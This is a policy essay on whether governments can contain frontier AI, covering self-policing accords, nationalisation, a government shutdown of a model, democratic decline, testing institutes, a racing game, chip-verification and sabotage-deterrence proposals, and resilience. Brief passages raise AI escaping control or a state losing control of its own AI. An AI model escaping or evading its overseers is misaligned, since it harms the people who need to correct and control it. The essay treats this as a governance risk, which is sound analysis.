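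Trump called the tech companies' accord on AI development "morally binding" and praised their "tremendous self-policing". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that he suggested about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. But the accord has no penalties, and some of the companies were already taking some of those steps.

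The arrangement is weaker than an ordinary financial audit. A publicly traded company must publish its accounts with the auditor's opinion, and executives can go to prison for falsifying them. Under the commitment, an AI auditor reports to the board of the company that pays for the audit. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and might have treated a broken promise as deception. Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

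The companies also plan to write their own rules. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a body provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Among other things, it would decide how companies report incidents. Altman reportedly told employees that the companies would have to set it up without the government.

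The government shut down a model in one evening in June, but in September it settled for a promise. Trump's dislike of regulation explains much of the difference. On the day of the signing he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power may explain some of the rest. A minister can ban a model with one letter and no staff, but supervising the training of every frontier model takes hundreds of experts, testing centres and years of practice. The government has only begun to develop this capacity, and in June it relied on a private company, Amazon, to find the problem.

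### Should the state own AI companies?

Ownership is the other way to make control permanent, and in 2026 American politicians began to discuss it seriously. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Trump, who had already taken a government stake in the chip company Intel, said in June that he wanted to discuss stakes in AI companies that "could be given to the American public". Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) cites press reports from July that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake.

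At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth about $42.6 billion, or a one-time sum of roughly $125 for each American. Half the company would have been worth about $1,250 per person. Trump said such deals would make the public "very rich", which would require AI companies to become many times more valuable than they are.

A 5% stake wouldn't give the government control of OpenAI either, but it could make the government a worse regulator, because it would lose money when it delayed an OpenAI model and gain when it delayed a competitor's. Mike Masnick, Techdirt's editor, thinks the offer looks more like a payment to avoid attacks by the president than a dividend for the public.

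Full nationalisation would give the government control. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls nationalisation a question of sovereignty. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and wants the government to take the companies without paying for them. He points to Anthropic's draft bill, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Ackerman is right that a company shouldn't decide how many deaths count as a catastrophe, but Congress could set a lower threshold without nationalising the companies.

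The best argument for nationalisation comes from AI companies' own warnings that frontier AI could kill millions of people. If they are right, it makes little sense to leave the technology with executives who answer to investors and are racing one another. A single public owner could stop the race inside one country and spend longer on safety, and any profits would go to the treasury.

Adam Thierer argues against nationalising AI companies in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks progress depends on many companies trying different things, and that officials who own the companies would choose which technical approaches deserve support. He also objects to government equity stakes, which he counts as "soft" nationalisation. He says the government can instead use broad taxes and general regulations to share the wealth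 or reduce the risks.

Thierer's argument about innovation is strong for ordinary software, but it won't persuade people who want frontier AI to advance more slowly. A better reason for them to hesitate is that nationalisation would give the president control of the models, and no independent company could refuse an order. It would also create the single national project that Forethought would accept only as a last resort.

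American law also makes it difficult for the government to take over a company. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, but that law mainly lets the president prioritize government orders and direct scarce materials. It doesn't clearly allow him to take a company's shares. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authorization from Congress, and he gave them back.

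### Does obedience show strength?

Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, although it thought the order was mistaken. This suggests that states can still command AI companies, but perhaps only because the companies still need courts to enforce their contracts, police to protect their data centres, visas for their researchers and permission to sell shares. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Investors are unlikely to want shares in a company whose products the government might switch off at any time.

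A state is powerful when people and companies can't do without it, whatever they privately think of it. They have always obeyed states mostly because they need them. The East India Company gave way to Parliament because its directors, property and credit were in London, and Yahoo gave way to France because it had a business there.

Governments' future control over AI companies depends on whether the companies continue to need them. The American government could cut most AI companies off from customers, chips or electricity tomorrow, and a better model wouldn't change that. A company would need the government less if its AI could defend its property, design and make its own chips in automated factories, and earn money from customers whom no single government controlled, but no company is near this. The company's dependence would also weaken if the government came to need the company more than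 the company needed the government, which is a more immediate possibility. Chatham House reports that Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations while the company was still in a legal battle with the Pentagon.

Companies can also influence the rules they follow, so their compliance doesn't necessarily show that the state controls them. The review period in the June executive order was reportedly cut from 90 days to 30 after the industry lobbied against it. Just Security argues that large AI companies may benefit from informal controls because they have access to officials that small competitors lack.

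So the June episode is strong evidence that the American government could stop a frontier model in 2026, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a company with the kind of lead Cotra describes. It is also weak evidence about most other governments, because if Peru or Portugal had sent Anthropic the same letter, the company could have stopped doing business in that country.

### The overmighty state

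A government that can control AI may also become too strong for its own citizens to restrain. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, examines this danger in the case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. It starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong. People live at the mercy of warlords, clans or companies if the state is too weak, and the state does as it pleases if society is too weak. Each has to keep growing stronger to keep up with the other.

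Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue that AI could push a free country out of the corridor on either side. It could give the state unprecedented powers of surveillance and control, creating what they call a despotic Leviathan. Or it could spread powerful abilities so widely that the state loses its legitimacy and its ability to govern, becoming what they call an absent Leviathan. Suleyman's main fear is close to the absent Leviathan, and an attempt to prevent that outcome could create a despotic one.

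They examine the danger at three levels. AI may replace the judgement of individual officials. Agencies may reorganise around large automated systems, which a few people at the top can redirect. And governments may use AI to learn what citizens want, which could make governments more responsive or help them manipulate opinion. Their proposed remedies include technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with real human oversight, and regulations that adapt as the technology changes.

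A strong state is much less dangerous when courts, newspapers, opposition parties and voters are strong too. The corridor metaphor helps explain this, though nobody can measure how close a country is to the corridor's edge. People in this debate often overlook it and ask only whether the state has too much power or too little. The June order increased the state's power over Anthropic without strengthening any check on the state, since the letter was confidential and no judge had reviewed it.

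Chokepoints can protect liberty, because a government that can make AI safe by supervising five companies doesn't need to watch 300 million people. If dangerous abilities spread through open-weight models, supervising companies is no longer enough, and a government determined to contain those abilities has to control what ordinary people download and run. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such a government to keep seeking more control. It might begin by licensing releases, then restrict open-weight models, and eventually limit where AI researchers can travel. Each new dual-use technology could start the process again.

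They recommend resilience instead, meaning better defences for hospitals, power grids and schools, screening of DNA orders, and payments to people who find security flaws. They admit that governments have neglected this work because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can act alone to restrict a company. Resilience also can't do everything. If one open-weight model made it easy to start a pandemic, few people would accept that the government should have relied only on defences such as air filters.

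Some power to stop a model in an emergency therefore seems worth having, provided officials can't keep using it in secret. Conner proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote of Congress to overturn them. A law could, for example, make every such order public within a week and end it after 30 days unless a judge agreed to extend it. The 30-day limit would not have affected the government's June order, which lasted 18 days.

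## The assumption of cohesive democracies that can coordinate

Suleyman's programme depends on states that are cohesive, liberal and democratic, competent, and able to coordinate. A law that ended emergency orders after 30 days would need much less, only a Congress able to pass it and a president willing to obey it. A state can meet one of Suleyman's four conditions and fail another. Norway is a cohesive liberal democracy but has no frontier AI company to regulate, and China has several strong AI companies but is not a democracy.

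Not every state has to meet the standard. About 82% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and China, so for frontier AI those two governments matter far more than the average across two hundred states.

### Do people trust their governments?

In late 2025 the OECD asked people in 33 member countries to rate their trust in their national government from 0 to 10. According to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), 40% gave a 6 or higher and 43% gave a 4 or lower. Most people trusted the government in only eight countries, including Switzerland, Norway, Canada and South Korea.

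Trust in government depends heavily on who is in power. OECD's *Socioeconomic conditions, political agency and trust* (2026) finds that 54% of people who voted for a governing party trust the government, compared with 28% of those who didn't. The civil service is supposed to be neutral, but trust in it is also split this way. The gap grew from 10 percentage points in 2021 to 15 in 2025, because trust fell among people who had voted for other parties. Civil servants would have to inspect data centres and laboratories to enforce rules on AI. If voters whose party lost think the inspectors work for the other side, those rules may last only until the government changes.

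The United States didn't take part, but a nonprofit group asked Americans the same question in spring 2026. Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports that 27% trusted the federal government, down from 33% a year earlier and 40% in 2022. The 2026 figure would rank the country 31st out of 39.

People can distrust a government and still obey it. Average trust was almost the same in 2025 as in 2021 in the countries that took part in every survey, and people trust the police, courts and armed forces more than the national government. But containing AI is the kind of task people least trust governments to handle. In the OECD's *Views of government decision making on complex policy issues and trust*, only 37% of people thought it likely that their government could work with companies, unions and others on long-term problems.

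A divided country can still agree on how to regulate a particular technology, but agreement doesn't guarantee enforcement. In April 2024 large majorities of both parties in the US Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. President Trump repeatedly put off enforcing it.

### How many are liberal democracies?

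The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of experts to rate how democratic each country is. It counts a country as an electoral democracy if its elections are free and fair, and as a liberal democracy if courts and the legislature also restrain the government and the law protects people's rights. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of liberal democracies as 31, down from 45 in 2009. These 31 countries contain 7% of the world's people, while 74% live in autocracies.

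Neither of the two leading AI powers is classed as a liberal democracy. China is a closed autocracy, meaning its people don't choose their rulers in multiparty elections. The United States dropped from liberal to electoral democracy in 2025, after more than 50 years as a liberal one. Nord and colleagues' score for how well Congress restrains the president fell by a third that year, to its lowest level in over a century, though the scores for elections held steady. Since 2000, only six countries have had a larger one-year fall in their overall score, and five of those had military coups. Britain is also classed as an electoral democracy.

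These classifications are uncertain for borderline countries. Nord and colleagues say the United States, Britain and Canada could each belong in the higher category. The ratings also rest on experts' opinions, and the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found in earlier data that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little global decline. World totals also depend heavily on a few big countries. According to the statistics site Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, but most of that fall occurred because India was reclassified.

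The fall in the score for Congress matters more for containment than the label does, because American officials already test frontier models under rules they haven't published, and Congress is one of the few bodies that could make the officials explain what they are doing.

Suleyman could take some comfort from the rest of the list, because several of the liberal democracies on it control chokepoints in the supply of AI chips. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Together these countries could stop almost anyone from building a large new data centre. So far, though, they have mostly followed the United States' lead. The Netherlands, for example, restricted sales of ASML's machines to China after years of American pressure.

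### Who can test a frontier model?

Competence on AI is easier to judge, because two governments have created bodies to test frontier models and published their budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had $11 million this year (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). At the current exchange rate, the British institute's budget is about eight times as large, although nearly all the companies it tests are American.

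The British institute shows how much a small body can do. DSIT, its parent ministry, says the institute has tested more than 30 models. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. The article also reports that staff got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give them hacking tips in about six hours. In April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

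But the institute can't order a company to do anything. Companies give it access voluntarily and don't tell it how they train their best models. It also pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down millions from AI companies to work there. The institute relies on its staff's sense of duty and the companies' goodwill, and it could lose both fairly quickly.

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in worse shape. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. A month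 earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. A president who favours one AI company, or is angry with another, would then be closer to the people who judge their models.

The centre's budget understates what the American government can do, since the National Security Agency also tests models in secret. That budget may grow, as the administration has asked Congress for $28 million for next year. But Gates and Szakal list speeding up the worldwide adoption of American AI among the purposes of the money, which is hard to reconcile with looking for reasons to hold a model back. Jay Obernolte, a congressman whose bill would establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

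Even $100 million is very little for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. Of the four parts of the best-case assumption, competence is the cheapest to fix, at least for testing. Supervising the companies would take many more people; for comparison, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had nearly 3,000 staff in recent years.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states have each promised to restrain their development of dangerous AI. Each can keep the promise or secretly race. If both restrain themselves, they get 3 each, and if both race, they get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 4, and the one it deceives gets 0. Without enforcement, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 instead of 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

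Now add a penalty. A state that races while its partner keeps its word is caught with probability *d* and then loses *L*. Let *c* be the chance that the partner keeps its word. On average, restraint is worth

*3c*

and racing is worth

*c(4 − dL) + (1 − c) = 3c + 1 − cdL*

Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if *c × d × L* is at least 1.

| Chance the partner keeps its word (*c*) | Chance of catching a cheat (*d*) | Smallest penalty that works (*L*) |
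|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 90% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 50% | 8 |

If there is a 50% chance that the other state will comply and a 50% chance that cheating will be detected, the penalty has to be 4, the cheat's entire payoff. No world court can impose that on a great power. The obvious penalty is for the deceived state to start racing too, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 4 to 1. With that penalty of 3 and a 50% chance of detection, each state would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will comply.

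A divided state is an unreliable partner for coordination even if its leaders are honest, because their opponents may win the next election and abandon what was agreed. President Obama agreed in 2015 to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme, and almost every Republican in Congress opposed the deal. President Trump abandoned it in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to it. If each new presidential term brought a 30% chance that the United States would drop an agreement, the agreement would have only a 34% chance of surviving three terms. Its partners would want either much better verification or much harsher penalties.

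Two treaties from 1972 fit the model fairly well. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, and each could check on the other by satellite. American satellites spotted a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Other governments couldn't confirm this for many years. So a dictatorship and a democracy that deeply distrusted each other could coordinate when cheating was easy to see. This counts against Suleyman's best case, which sets conditions that some agreements don't need.

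AI is harder to monitor than missiles but easier to monitor than biological weapons. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is training a new weapon or answering homework questions.

Another assumption of the game is that winning a race benefits the winner. Leaders might come to believe that a state racing alone would probably lose control of its own AI. If that cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2, restraint would be worthwhile even without a penalty for racing, provided each state thought the other at least 50% likely to keep its word. Convincing both governments of the danger could therefore do more than inspections, though this would be hard before any such loss of control had happened.

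### Talks in 2026

Governments reached no agreement of this kind that year. At the G7 summit in June, they discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would decide which countries get access to the most advanced AI but wouldn't limit what anyone builds. Chatham House expected it to increase other countries' fear of being left behind. Even close allies couldn't rely on access. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the American order of 12 June took it away within days.

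The United Nations has moved slowly on autonomous weapons. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. If METR's trend continued, the length of task AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in those two years.

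Contacts between the United States and China matter most, and they have been limited. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible, but it required little of either side, and neither can verify that the other is keeping it. Chatham House saw promising signs of further talks in July 2026, but thought rivalry would make it hard for the two governments to agree on safety. It also noted that the Trump administration prefers deals with single countries to negotiations that include everyone.

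Governments have shown that they can meet and make promises about AI, but they have not yet accepted a limit that would require them to give something up and that a rival could verify.

### Plan A

Some researchers have tried to design an agreement that would work between states that don't trust each other. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published one in 2026 called Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes its main rules:

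- Chip factories, large buyers and data centres register with the government and accept inspections.
- Anyone who resells AI chips needs permission.
- Data centres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and can prove which code they are running.
- Eventually, either the United States or China can halt the chips at any time.

The deal is meant to be "trustless", so that neither country can cheat even if it wants to. In the game, inspections would raise the chance of detecting cheating towards 100%, and the power to halt the chips would stop a cheating country before it gained much. The two governments would then gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI's abilities over about a decade. Companies would have to publish their research, and other countries would get a share of the compute for joining. The planners hope that by 2035 about ten companies in three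 to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

Critics mostly objected that tracking every chip would require a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027*, replies that governments already do something similar with addictive medicines. Manufacturers and pharmacies register and submit to inspections, and most other people hardly notice. A leading AI chip costs about $40,000, so phones and laptops don't contain one. Training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret.

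This is a good answer to the surveillance objection for now. The plan would restrict freedom, which Astral Codex Ten accepts. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. A government could also adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as that ban, and leave out the parts that spread it.

Algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for verification. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After three years, a hidden data centre would need less than 4% as many chips as before. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites and would be less likely to catch a cheat. Plan A would make this worse in one respect, because it requires companies to publish their methods.

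Another difficulty is that the halt switch would let each country shut down data centres that its main rival's hospitals and banks may come to depend on. The two governments would also need a good deal of trust in each other while building the system, even though it would need little once finished. The planners themselves don't expect governments to consider the idea seriously until 2028 or 2029.

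### Deterrence by sabotage

Another proposal does not require states to agree. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers will sabotage any rival that seems close to using AI to dominate the world, or to losing control of its AI. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.

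A state would begin by spying on the rival's AI company. It might then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary failures because training runs often go wrong anyway. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Burying a data centre would give only limited protection, because spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would also make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

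Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary pause would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid, and because nobody could verify it. A state that uses sabotage depends on its own spies and hackers, so it doesn't matter whether the rival is honest, democratic or united. They still want the two sides to talk. They recommend that states explain in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and open them to inspection so that nobody attacks an ordinary chatbot service by mistake.

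The main objection to sabotaging a rival's AI project is that a state may attack a harmless one by mistake. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a state may not be able to tell when a rival's project has become dangerous. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has a project worth sabotaging. Spies notice such a project 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About two in three alarms would then be false. A state that acted on all of them would often attack a harmless project, and the rival might respond with something worse.

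History also gives some reason to doubt that states would act. From 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from testing its own in 1949. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but they didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In both cases the United States accepted a rival's new weapon rather than risk a war. Covert sabotage is less risky than bombing, so it may well happen, but the computer worm Stuxnet only delayed Iran's enrichment of uranium. A threat to delay a rival by a few months is useful, but it is much weaker than the nuclear threat that gave MAIM its name.

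### If the best case is false

The best-case assumption of cohesive democracies that can coordinate is mostly false of the states that matter most. Complete containment is therefore unlikely, but partial containment still reduces the risk. In the earlier formula for engineered pathogens, stopping nine in ten attempts lowers the expected rate of catastrophes from one every ten years to one every hundred. A divided government with a poor record on civil liberties can still require companies to screen DNA orders, and an American law could affect perhaps half the world's orders, regardless of what other governments did.

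Each failing also changes which measures make sense. Where the parties are far apart, a vaccine factory is a better investment than a licensing system that the next president can abolish, because nobody gains much by tearing down a factory. Where Congress and the courts are weak, emergency powers over AI are more dangerous, and short time limits on those powers matter more. Where the testing body has little money, officials will have to trust much of what the companies tell them.

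If a single escaped AI system or black-ball weapon, in Bostrom's sense, could destroy civilisation, stopping most of them would only postpone the disaster. Suleyman's pessimism is most reasonable for dangers like these, though the delay would still be useful if people used it to develop better defences.

### Would autocracies do better?

Someone who cares only about containment might conclude that it requires stronger rulers rather than better democracies. An autocracy can act without waiting for courts or elections. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group two days before it was due. It would have been the largest in history. Since 2023, companies in China have had to register chatbots with a regulator before offering them to the public. China's government can also keep a promise to a foreign rival for decades if it wants to,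 because no opposition party can win power and drop it.

Speed is a smaller advantage for autocracies than it seems, since the American government also took a frontier model off the market in one evening. Their bigger weakness is that officials have strong reasons to hide bad news, and a government can't contain a danger that its own officials conceal from it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease.

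An autocracy may also want the technology for itself. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. China has allowed its companies to publish most of the strongest open-weight models, which is the opposite of containing them. Its leaders might suddenly ban this, and they would probably enforce the ban well. So autocracies may be better at carrying out a decision to contain AI, but there is little sign that they are more likely to make the right decision. Their citizens would also have no way to correct a wrong one.

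### Spreading the defences

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue for strengthening many separate defences, run by many institutions, instead of seeking a stronger central controller. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands is a brittle policy because it depends on one chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the whole policy could fail at once, and the damage would be greater if a country had neglected its other defences.

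Several mediocre defences can be safer than one excellent one. Suppose a single chokepoint stops 95% of attacks, so 5% get through. Five independent defences that each stop only half would let through about 3%. Losing one of the five would raise that share to only about 6%, whereas losing the chokepoint would let everything through. Real defences are less independent than this, because one clever AI system might defeat several of them in the same way.

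Kapoor and Narayanan point to computer security as a precedent. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers could take down leading shopping sites. Software makers responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing their code automatically and paying people who reported flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and think earlier government help might have reduced the harm.

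In November 2026 they returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The paper takes a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. The three researchers say AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will determine its effects. They call for institutional reform and describe society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

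Resilience suits existing states better than Suleyman's programme does. It needs less international coordination, because a country that protects its own hospitals and power stations benefits whatever its rivals do. It also relies partly on local governments and civil servants, whom people in the OECD's survey trusted more than the national government.

But resilience still requires a competent state, because someone has to help the small towns and clinics that can't defend themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan say decades of added procedures and veto points have left the American government bad at this work. A lack of competence does less damage here, though, because the work doesn't have to succeed everywhere. A hospital that replaces its old computers is safer even if the hospital in the next town doesn't.
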